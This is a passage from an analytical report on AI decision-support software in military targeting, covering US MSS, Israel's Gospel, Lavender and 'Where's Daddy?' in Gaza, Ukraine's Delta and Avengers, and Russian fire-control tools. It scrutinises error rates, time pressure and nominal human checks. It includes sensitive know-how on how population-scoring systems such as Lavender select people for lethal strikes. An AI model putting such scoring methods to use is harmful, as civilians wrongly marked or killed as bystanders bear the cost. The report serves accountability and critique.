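Critics have focused on the person who approves the system's recommendations. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button does not in itself demonstrate control, because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports testimony from Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics. He would ask how a system fails in a particular setting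 and whether anyone can reconstruct its advice afterwards, rather than focus on its degree of autonomy, since a small change in input may greatly change a statistical model's answer. Feldstein adds that when one system combines so much of the intelligence, a single design flaw can do outsized damage. Scharre made the same point about weapons that share their code.

The critics don't have error rates either, and nobody has shown that strikes planned on MSS go wrong more often than those planned without it. The Somalia case can't establish this. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, is perhaps the most useful voice in the dispute because he doesn't think the main issue is whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilians often died because nobody challenged false assumptions. AI that copies the existing process will make the same errors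 faster. He wants armed forces to check the results of their strikes and to order software that helps prevent civilian harm, which they rarely do.

The Pentagon presumably has, or could collect, the data that would settle much of this: how long analysts look at a detection, how many detections they reject, and how often strikes made with MSS hit the wrong target compared with strikes made without it. But it seems to be disclosing less. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by late November, President Trump had ordered a rebrand of the AI office that oversees MSS, and experts were urging the office to publish the kind of information it used to supply.

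### What people still do

According to public evidence, a person still acts at every step of a strike made through MSS. The table lists people's tasks at each step and how each task could become a formality.

| Step | What a person does | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Confirms or rejects the software's label | Too many labels for the time available |
| Fix and track | Compares sources and confirms what the object is | An outdated entry looks as reliable as a new one |
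| Target | Selects the target and picks from ranked weapons | The ranking leaves out waiting, or the enemy's reaction |
| Decision to use force | Orders the strike | The officer sees a finished package and approves it |
| Engage | Fires the weapon or flies the aircraft | The crew may know only the coordinates |
| Assess | Judges the damage from the video | Nobody checks who else was there |

None of these checks stopped the Minab strike, and a moving target leaves less time for each. In November 2026 states met at the United Nations to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The definition before them requires a single system to both select and strike a target, so MSS does not count as an autonomous weapon and the treaty would not cover it.

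## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Israel's targeting software in Gaza would also fall outside that treaty. Programs proposed buildings and people as targets, officers approved the strikes, and pilots dropped the bombs. Most of what the public knows about these programs comes from two investigations by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The outlets interviewed intelligence officers, some of whom had used the software in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Israel's military rejects much of what those officers said, and the main dispute is over how carefully people checked the software's output.

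### The Gospel: buildings

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Israel's military, the IDF, says it first used the program in a 2021 operation (IDF, 2024). The program combines data from separate databases and points an intelligence analyst to objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. The analyst is then supposed to examine the evidence and decide whether each one is a lawful target. A second intelligence officer has to approve the finding, and a commander decides whether to strike.

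The first investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One, who had worked in the unit that produces targets, said that staff there followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The military had set up the unit in 2019 to speed up target production. Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff at the time, later said that the system produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 operation, whereas the military had sometimes produced 50 a year in Gaza before.

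The supply of targets mattered because Israel had run out of them in earlier conflicts. Former officers told +972 Magazine that the air force had no targets of military value left by about ten days into the 2021 operation and three weeks into the 2014 war. The military's strike totals show that this changed greatly in 2023.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
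| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, the software would have supplied only 3,500 new targets in those 35 days. The rest must have come from lists drawn up before the war, other methods or much faster production. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) quotes an Israeli colonel who said in October 2023 that AI had for the first time let the military assemble targets faster than it could attack them.

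### Lavender: people

Six intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) said the Lavender program gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The program drew on surveillance of most of the territory's 2.3 million people.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning". Its main evidence is a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, which describes either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The developers start with a list of people the military already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled because nobody has established whether they are militants. The program looks for characteristics that people on the list share, then for other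 people who have them. Officers choose the score above which a person can become a target.

A book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, gives a similar list from three people familiar with the systems, which also includes being named in Hamas files.

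Changing phones and addresses is a much weaker reason for suspicion during a war. Bombing and evacuation orders displaced about 1.7 million people in Gaza, who often lost or shared their phones. Unless the developers corrected for this, a model trained on peacetime behaviour could have rated ordinary displaced people as more suspicious as the war went on.

According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, another weakness was that the training data included data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and from civil defence workers, whom the source did not regard as militants. A program trained on rescue workers' calls is more likely to mark other people who make similar calls.

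At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, which an officer could do by listening to a recording of the target's voice. This check could not catch a man marked by mistake. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

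### "Where's Daddy?": homes

The third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool, but not the technical details. It warns that phone location data is too imprecise for this purpose, and that a phone does not reliably show where its owner is. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the air force bombed that person at home with his family.

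Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to those being tracked, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

Another tool used phone data to estimate how many civilians were still in an area. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one by the share of residents who appeared to have left. Officers told journalists that these estimates influenced what the military could do in a block and which weapons it could use. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looks like related data in the code of the military's evacuation website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. If the estimate for a block is too low, a commander may bomb the block believing it is nearly empty.

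### Who supplied the numbers

The best-known figures vary a great deal in how well sources support them.

| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
| 100 new targets a day in 2021 | Kochavi, in a newspaper interview |
| 15,000 targets struck in 35 days | The military's spokesperson |
| 37,000 people marked | Four anonymous intelligence officers |
| About 10 percent wrongly marked | Anonymous officers, describing an internal check |
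| 20 seconds per target | One anonymous senior officer, B. |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two anonymous officers |
| Only unguided bombs used on junior militants | Three anonymous officers |

The 20-second check was one man's routine, though it has become a standard example of a human in the loop who adds nothing. He also said he did "dozens" of these checks a day, and sixty would have taken 20 minutes. This suggests the checks were short mostly because of policy rather than lack of time, though each target needed other work too.

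The officers' accounts do not always agree. Several said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If both are right, the air force bombed straight from Lavender's lists only very briefly. Another source described the list growing to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

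*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the Israeli military put speed ahead of accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel played a limited part in targeting, and writes that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. Outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

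### The military's reply

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the military's response to the second investigation. The response describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the military may attack. It says analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. It also says the military weighs the expected civilian harm separately for every strike, which contradicts the officers who described a fixed allowance.

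In its longer account, updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that neither program can be the sole basis for choosing a target. It says the programs make analysis more precise by bringing analysts all the relevant information. It went further in a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, saying the tools had "minimised collateral damage". It has not published figures that would let anyone test this, such as how often analysts reject a suggestion.

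Much of the reply describes rules, and officers in a busy operations room may not have followed an order that analysts must examine every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the two accounts agree on much of what the tools do. A program designed as a reference database may still be used in practice to confirm targets. The same article reports an Israeli account of a later stage, in which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers in a "target room" review the recommendations and sometimes send them back. If that review was thorough, a hasty first check would matter less, but the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described no such review for junior militants.

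In its April 2024 reply, the military also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is harder to reconcile with the record. In the Unit 8200 presentation a year earlier, an officer had described a program that searched for new terrorists by ranking people on their resemblance to known militants. The officer said that the program had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and that people made the final decisions. Lavender could still be just a database if a different program calculates the scores, but the military denied using any such program.

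### What a 10 percent error rate means

If 10 percent of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the list contained

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

people who did not belong on it. The true number could be quite different. If "several hundred" names meant 300, chance alone would leave the error rate anywhere between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The 10 percent error rate also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that the program then began to mark police and civil defence workers. The list peaked at 37,000 people, at a time when Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. With a 10 percent error rate, that list would contain 33,300 real militants, more than the estimated Hamas membership. Islamic Jihad's members could account for the difference,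 and the estimate was rough, but the gap suggests that the error rate at the peak may have been above 10 percent.

The 3,700 is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the air force did not necessarily attack everyone who was marked, and no source says how many of the 37,000 it did attack. The check that a target was male would also have removed some of the errors, and some strikes hit a house when the target was elsewhere.

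The figure also leaves out most of the civilians who died in such strikes. The officers said that the air force attacked junior militants mainly at home, usually at night, with their families present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it carries out 1,000 such strikes, and that each kills the marked person and five civilians. With a 10 percent error rate, 5,100 civilians die, of whom 100 were wrongly marked and 5,000 were bystanders. Eliminating the errors would save 100 civilians, while reducing the number of bystanders killed per strike from five to four would save 1,000.

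Finally, the sample measured whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also runs a government. A clerk employed by Hamas could therefore have counted as a correct result, even though affiliation alone does not make someone a target under the laws of war.

### The software and the policy

The programs scored people, suggested buildings and reported when a phone reached a house, while humans made the other decisions. According to the officers, the army decided after 7 October that it could target any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, whatever his rank. It had previously reserved such attacks for senior commanders. The army also decided what score made someone a target, how thoroughly to check each target and how many civilians could die in a strike.

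The number of civilian deaths the army would accept in a strike changed while the software stayed the same. B. said the limit was 15 per junior militant in the first week, fell to five, which made attacks "really difficult", and then rose again. For senior commanders, the officers said, the army sometimes accepted more than 100. A US general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State has said the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Under that rule, the army would have bombed far fewer homes using the same list from Lavender.

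One officer said the air force targeted unimportant people with unguided bombs that brought down the whole house, because it made no sense to waste expensive bombs on them. The military answers that most of its munitions were guided. US intelligence estimated that about 45 percent were unguided, so both statements could be true.

The timing of the strikes also suggests that the software was not the main cause of the opening bombardment. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, and then about 410 a day over the next 30. The heaviest bombing came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Half of the targets in those five days were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such targets in earlier wars said the attacks were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. On 9 October the military's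 spokesperson said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The Gospel may have helped to fill the target lists before the war, but the emphasis on damage did not come from the software.

Still, the policy depended on the software. Officers used to spend a long time confirming that one person was a senior militant and finding out where he lived and when he was at home. They could do that for a few dozen people, but not for tens of thousands. Sylvia (2025) concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, when it could have used a higher threshold for identification to make targeting more selective. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, adds that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. On this view, human approval served to provide a justification for each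 strike.

Some lawyers and campaigners partly blame the scoring itself. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, whereas a suspicion score works against that presumption. An analysis discussed by Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If these critics are right, stricter limits on civilian deaths would have reduced the harm without making the program lawful.

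B., who also criticised the policy, gave the best argument for relying on the program. Everyone in the operations room had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His worry about human judgment that week was reasonable, but grieving and angry people also chose the threshold and the number of acceptable deaths, and the program applied their choices to thousands of families.

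### Harm without an exchange

Nadibaidze and colleagues, among others, complain that the debate about autonomous weapons overshadowed decision support, and Gaza is the strongest case for that complaint. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) classes Lavender and the Gospel as tools for drawing inferences from data and treats autonomous weapons separately.

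Yet nothing in these reports resembles a flash war. There is no sign that Hamas had software that responded to Israeli strikes at machine speed, and bombing a junior militant's home did not trigger any opposing system to fire. The pressure for speed came from inside the Israeli military. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and an officer could have stopped for a day without losing a battle to a faster machine. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use time pressure it created itself to excuse weaker checks.

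Israel's use of target-generation systems in Gaza shows that people who worried only about autonomous weapons overlooked a serious danger, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they were wrong to fear runaway escalation.

### Lebanon and Iran

There is less reporting on Israel's use of such software in its later wars, which were against opponents with more missiles. *When algorithms decide who dies*, in the Lebanese newspaper Annahar, argues that Israel's assassinations in Lebanon in 2024 followed the same pattern. But the Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War* found no documented proof that Israel had used Lavender, the Gospel or "Where's Daddy?" in Lebanon or Iran in the 2026 war. It infers from the speed and number of attacks that similar tools may have been used.

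A copy of Lavender would be difficult to build for use in Iran. The researcher de Roucy-Rochegonde told Dawn that the program worked because it covered a very small area whose residents Israel already watched closely. ynet's *The first AI war?* reports that Microsoft blocked Israel's Unit 8200 from its cloud services in September 2025 after finding that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

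Israel targeted Iran's leaders by tracking specific people whose names it already knew. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a multi-year effort by Unit 8200 and the Mossad spy agency to learn where the leaders were at any moment. When a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February moved to the morning, Israel moved its attack as well. AI reportedly helped analyse the leaders' communications, a much narrower task than scoring a whole population.

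The military has been more open about its planning software. ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an interview with the colonel whose unit develops it, describes a program called Loham that matches the list of targets with available aircraft, bombs and fuel. Another program, Genie, is a chatbot that has access to classified orders and advises commanders on managing combat. The article gives a total of more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, over twice the daily rate of the first five weeks in Gaza, but it does not separate Israeli strikes from American ones. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Economist, reports that Israel came to joint planning with thousands of Iranian targets already matched to munitions. A European general quoted there said that Israel gave its software more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have been allowed to give.

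The military says that a person still makes every decision to fire. But one of the newer programs, Tashan, responds directly to what the enemy does. ynet reports that it helps the air force locate missile launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire. Double-checking a launcher's location may give it time to escape, whereas double-checking a house in Gaza where a family was asleep rarely risked losing the target.

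## Ukraine's battlefield management software

A howitzer crew that has just fired will try to leave before anyone fires back. Israel's Tashan program tackles the problem of hitting missile launchers before they move, and Ukraine and Russia face the same problem with artillery all day along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. Both armies have software that lets them fire on a target within minutes of spotting it. Their war is therefore the best available evidence of what happens when both sides speed up their targeting.

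### Delta and the shared map

Ukraine's main system, Delta, began with volunteers. After fighting with Russian-backed separatists broke out in 2014, a group called Aerorozvidka flew reconnaissance drones to help Ukrainian gunners aim. The drones found targets, but the coordinates passed through a chain of radio calls and often reached the gunners after the target had gone, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). The volunteers responded by creating a digital map on which people could pin what they had seen.

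For years the army mostly kept using paper maps. In 2022, when Russian columns advanced on Kyiv, one of the group's founders used Delta to find their weak points, partly from tips sent by civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. The Defence Ministry took over the system in 2023, and by August 2025 it had reached every level of the armed forces.

The map now combines drone video, satellite pictures, ground cameras and soldiers' reports. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that the wait for a new commercial satellite picture of the same place fell from hours in 2022 to minutes in 2025. A program called Griselda extracts the useful parts of intercepted Russian messages. It is one of several tools described in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (2025) by Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher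 who used to advise the Ukrainian government. Civilians still contribute through an app whose 200,000 active users report incoming missiles and drones.

In 2024 soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, also by Bondar. Each entry has a picture and details of its source, so a gunner who doubts it can contact the person who made the report. Delta also keeps old data. One officer showed the New York Times reporters the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when somebody first saw it, which Ukrainian units had attacked it, and how often. With a history like that, the people planning the strike might have seen the 2019 note about the school in Minab.

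Delta's servers are in other countries, out of reach of Russian missiles, but soldiers at the front need an internet connection to use them. Most get it from Starlink, the satellite network of the US company SpaceX. Ukraine had as many as 200,000 Starlink terminals by October 2025. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that a single company could restrict the service.

Ukraine depended even more on foreign companies at first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its forces lacked their own software for handling intelligence in real time in February 2022 and accepted help from private firms. Palantir supplied its software for free. One of its products, Gotham, looks for links between data such as satellite images, radar tracks and bank transactions, according to The Insider. Ukraine has since gained a state-controlled platform, Delta, though it is unclear how much targeting still uses Palantir's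 software.

### From a sighting to a shot

Vezha, Delta's video component, gathers live drone feeds, and the ministry's detection software, Avengers, searches them. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, coloured frames appeared on the video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange when friend and foe were hard to tell apart. Then a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which placed a marker on the map that every nearby unit could see, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first one missed. The officer sent the location and the video to two other units so they could try.

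Crews flying in the same area can easily jam each other, so they book their flights in Mission Control, a Delta application that looks like a spreadsheet. It handled about 106,000 missions a month in 2024.

For artillery, somebody also has to work out how to aim the gun. Kropyva, which volunteers developed in the mid-2010s, does this on a tablet, replacing paper maps and hand calculation. It can run without an internet connection, and its updates can correct for the different propellant charges that donor countries supply. GIS Arta, another volunteer project, links observers and drones with the guns. After the strike, crews can use Vezha to judge the damage and record the result on the map.

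People do a lot of the work in this sequence. An officer has to confirm that the red frame marks a soldier and enter the coordinates, and pilots still fly most of the drones, as Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* notes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine requires developers to follow its rules on the ethical use of AI to receive grants from Brave1, the state's defence technology programme. This gives developers a reason to comply only if they need the money.

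### What the 70 percent leaves out

The ministry says Avengers identifies 70 percent of enemy military equipment in real time and analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry does not say how often the software wrongly marks something as enemy equipment.

Suppose the video shows 1,000 Russian vehicles and Avengers finds 700. If it also wrongly marks 78 tractors, wrecks and Ukrainian trucks, about 90 percent of its detections are correct, but if it wrongly marks 700, only half are. The ministry could truthfully report in both cases that Avengers finds 70 percent of the Russian vehicles, but the second case would waste far more of the duty officers' time, and some of the mistakes could put Ukrainian soldiers in danger.

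It is also unclear how anyone counted the 30 percent of vehicles that Avengers missed, since that requires another way of knowing they were there. If analysts rewatched a sample of the video, the 70 percent is a share of what people could see, and it leaves out any howitzer hidden well enough to fool both people and software. If the ministry used labelled pictures from past missions, the result may not hold for new camouflage or the first snow. A tank visible in 100 frames and detected in one could count as a success or as 99 failures, depending on whether the test counted vehicles or frames.

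UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* traces the figure to a 2025 ministry statement, so it is also older than it looks. The statement added that the software needs 2.2 seconds to detect an object. Either Avengers has not improved since then or nobody has published a new measurement. The same article, published on a state-backed site in October 2026, puts the number of streams at more than 50,000 a month, so the ministry's two totals may come from different dates or count different things.

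Software that finds 70 percent of the vehicles could still be very useful. If the average stream lasted an hour (an invented figure), watching 100,000 streams would keep about 625 people busy full time. Using the software is better than leaving the video unwatched, as long as officers don't assume that an unmarked field is empty.

### AI, maps and drones

Ukrainian forces now fire much sooner after a sighting than they used to. The available figures measure slightly different things.

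| Source | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Detection to opening fire, coordinated by hand | 15–20 minutes or longer | Not given |
| Khartiia Corps officer, quoted by Méheut and Konovalova | Report of a position to the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| Bondar | Coordination of indirect fire by armoured units, using a program called Armor | 20–25 minutes | 5–7 minutes |
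| Kostiuk and colleagues | Sensor-to-shooter time with satellite internet | Not given | Under 5 minutes |

The times in all four rows are counted from when somebody has found the target. Avengers has finished its part by then, so it can't explain the quarter of an hour that gunners have saved. Most of that saving probably comes from shared coordinates, automatic aiming calculations and a working internet connection, none of which requires machine learning. The ministry says algorithms that rank targets also help crews choose a weapon, but it doesn't say how much time they save. Outsiders often cannot tell which technologies a system contains, as Nadibaidze and colleagues caution, so nobody can work out exactly how much time each one saves.

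History supports this reading. Kropyva was in use years before Avengers, and Delta was still mainly a map when it helped to defend Kyiv. CEPA, a US think tank, compares Delta to the operations rooms of the Battle of Britain in 1940, where staff successfully combined reports from radar and human observers into one picture without computers.

Procedures mattered too, because a shared map saves little time if a battery has to wait for a distant headquarters to approve each shot. Early in the war, Ukrainian commanders gave junior officers wide authority to act on what they saw. Bondar concludes that advanced equipment often underperforms without the right people and organisation.

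AI contributes more at the find stage, but even there its share was small in 2024. Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, while soldiers were adding roughly 138,000 objects a week to the map. The comparison is rough because the map also includes trenches and other things that Avengers may not look for. The software's share may also have grown since then.

The number of drones also matters. A RUSI study cited in Defense One's *How drones, data, and AI transformed our military* (2025) found that tactical drones were inflicting about two thirds of Russian losses. The Defence Ministry's count of drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, according to Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026). Delta had reached the whole force before January, so its introduction cannot explain the rise by itself.

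These hits are better documented than most wartime claims, because troops upload video of them to Delta and specialists at Brave1 check it. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment, so some of the increase may come from more thorough recording. A hit means only that the drone struck its intended target. The ministry attributes 320,000 dead or seriously wounded Russian soldiers to more than 2 million hits this year, or about one casualty for every six hits.

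AI's clearest benefit may be that it reduces the number of drones needed. With AI guidance, crews can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, according to a Bondar study reported in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Bondar also judges, in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, that the country's most significant AI advances have been in autonomous systems. Ukraine is therefore weaker evidence that military AI is mainly for intelligence than Delta's prominence suggests.

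Decision support is also moving further along the kill chain. The ministry's AI centre has built SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions using data from Delta and other software. In August 2026 the centre's head, Danylo Tsvok, said commanders would soon be able to test it when planning attacks.

### Russia's command software

Russian troops also started with whatever apps they could find, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and sharing drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, although many soldiers kept using it, and in early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware began leaking users' locations and files. These details come from Bondar's CSIS study, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels.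 Those sources are better evidence of what developers are building than of how well it works in battle.

The closest Russian counterpart to Kropyva is a pair of programs, Glaz and Groza. A drone pilot using Glaz places a crosshair on the target and clicks once. Glaz extracts the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. When the first shell lands, the pilot moves the crosshair to the point of impact and Groza calculates the correction. CSIS says this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. As in Ukraine, the speedup comes from ordinary calculation and a direct data link. Trial versions appear to have reached Russian units in early 2024, and the software was fairly widespread by August 2025.

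Russia has had more difficulty building an equivalent of Delta. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. An earlier Russian system had failed in the field because its data links were unreliable and it was vulnerable to jamming. Its apparent successor, Svod, was due to begin trials with troops in autumn 2025. Ukrainian military sources have also described a Russian program called Astra-M that resembles Delta, but it is unclear how many units have it. In August 2026, Bondar still thought Ukraine had an edge.

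The Russian military's use of AI is uneven in a similar way to Ukraine's. It considers its image and sound recognition fairly mature, but its text analysis has barely got beyond early research. This handicaps headquarters, where commanders and staff spend more than 55 percent of their planning time on documents. Under Russian doctrine, AI processes data and forecasts how a battle might go, while commanders make the decisions.

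### Speed at the front and escalation beyond it

Fast targeting by both armies has made the front more destructive and slowed movement along it. Méheut and Konovalova describe a "kill zone" miles wide, where drones can quickly spot and hit anything that moves, and report that Ukraine's drones have brought Russian advances to a near standstill. The war in Ukraine fits King's forecast of faster strikes and slower campaigns better than the Iran war does, because in Ukraine the danger of moving in the open holds armies back.

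The software has not produced a flash war, partly because these kill chains are still slow for one. In the earlier invented example, leaders needed ten minutes to stop an exchange, and a reply every four minutes would allow only two replies in that time. More importantly, both armies already attack nearly everything they can find and reach at the front. Hitting a howitzer in four minutes instead of 20 increases the other side's losses but gives that side little new reason to widen the war.

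Governments have made the decisions that could widen the war, and a faster kill chain has had little to do with them. Neither side's long-range strike campaign depends on hitting a target within minutes of seeing it. Western allies limited Ukraine's access to long-range weapons, so Ukraine relied heavily on its own drones to strike deep inside Russia. In 2024 it attacked a refinery about 900 miles away and Olenya air base, about 1,200 miles away. Russia's missile and drone salvos increasingly seem intended to punish and coerce Ukraine rather than to help troops at the front, according to CSIS's *Operational Fires in the Age of Punishment*.

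The war came closest to the kind of incident that worries flash-war theorists when 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace on 10 September 2025. Dutch F-35s shot at them with missiles that cost nearly $2 million each, although some of the targets were decoys worth about $10,000. NATO fired only in defence and did not attack the drones' launch sites. Governments had time to discuss what the intrusion meant.

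This restraint is only limited reassurance, because Russia and Ukraine were already in a full-scale war before either had such fast software across its forces. Their experience is therefore little evidence of whether the same speed could turn a crisis into a war. One mistaken strike could change far more in a crisis than on an active front. NATO armies are now acquiring the same tools. *Germany first country to receive access to Ukraine's Delta combat system* (Heins, 2026) reports that Germany became the first country to get access to Delta in November 2026, though not to Ukraine's combat data.

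## Exercises that time the path from sensor to weapon

NATO armies that are not at war have to use exercises to measure gains in targeting speed. In an exercise, unlike in combat, the organisers can time how long it takes from a sensor picking up a target to a crew getting the order to fire, then repeat the problem with different software. Many of the best-known figures for AI-assisted targeting come from such tests, including the claim that 20 people using MSS can do work that took 2,000 in 2003.

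### Scarlet Dragon

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that commands several divisions, started the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020 and used them to develop MSS. In the first one, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open. The system passed the tank's position to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. That transfer took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. By 2024 it took less than one minute, the corps's deputy commander said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

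The 743 minutes is a poor baseline because it is the time a new system took when first used, not the time experienced soldiers took without it. At another exercise that autumn, Army officials said the older process took about 20 minutes. By that measure, the software saved about 19 minutes rather than 12 hours.

The comparison with 2003 comes from the CSET study *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

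The study gives no number of targets, hours worked or error rate to support the comparison, and Probasco says it would be inappropriate to publish details of a system still in use. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), dates the result to 2022, before the exercise the researchers watched, so they may have relied on what participants told them.

The two teams also had different jobs. The 2003 cell supported an invasion against an enemy who moved, hid and shot back. It may have needed several shifts. If its 2,000 people worked in three shifts and the 20 were all on duty together, the ratio is about 33 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. That would still be a large saving, and some saving is easy to believe because MSS replaced so much manual work.

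More recent Scarlet Dragon exercises are even harder to use as measurements. In December 2025, soldiers practised driving a rocket launcher off a transport aircraft while MSS sent it targets. One participant quoted in the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* liked that the exercise had no "defined timelines or deliverables". That format is sensible for trying out ideas but produces few numbers.

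### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders want MSS to help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. That is one every

3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 3.6 seconds

If 20 people decide in parallel, each has 20 × 3.6 = 72 seconds per decision, provided they do nothing else. If two of them have to look at every target, the time falls to 36 seconds.

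The average is misleading because some decisions are easy. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 detections are obvious mistakes that take ten seconds each to dismiss. The 20 people have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour and would spend 9,000 on dismissals. That leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100 targets, which is enough for a careful look. But if a single commander has to approve all 100 strikes in that hour, the commander has only 36 seconds for each. Adding analysts doesn't give the commander more time, and usually far fewer people have the authority to use force than work on finding targets.

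*XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a Field Artillery Association article by a targeting officer, describes an exercise the corps named after the goal. In June 2023 the organisers injected thousands of detections to put the analysts under stress. Whenever the corps's analysts accept or reject a detection, their answer also helps improve the models. The article does not report how many decisions they made in an hour or how many were wrong. In a January 2023 exercise, it says, the corps showed it could complete the approval process for sensitive targets within two hours. The officer presents this as an achievement, and it probably is one, but two hours is 100 times as long as 72 seconds.

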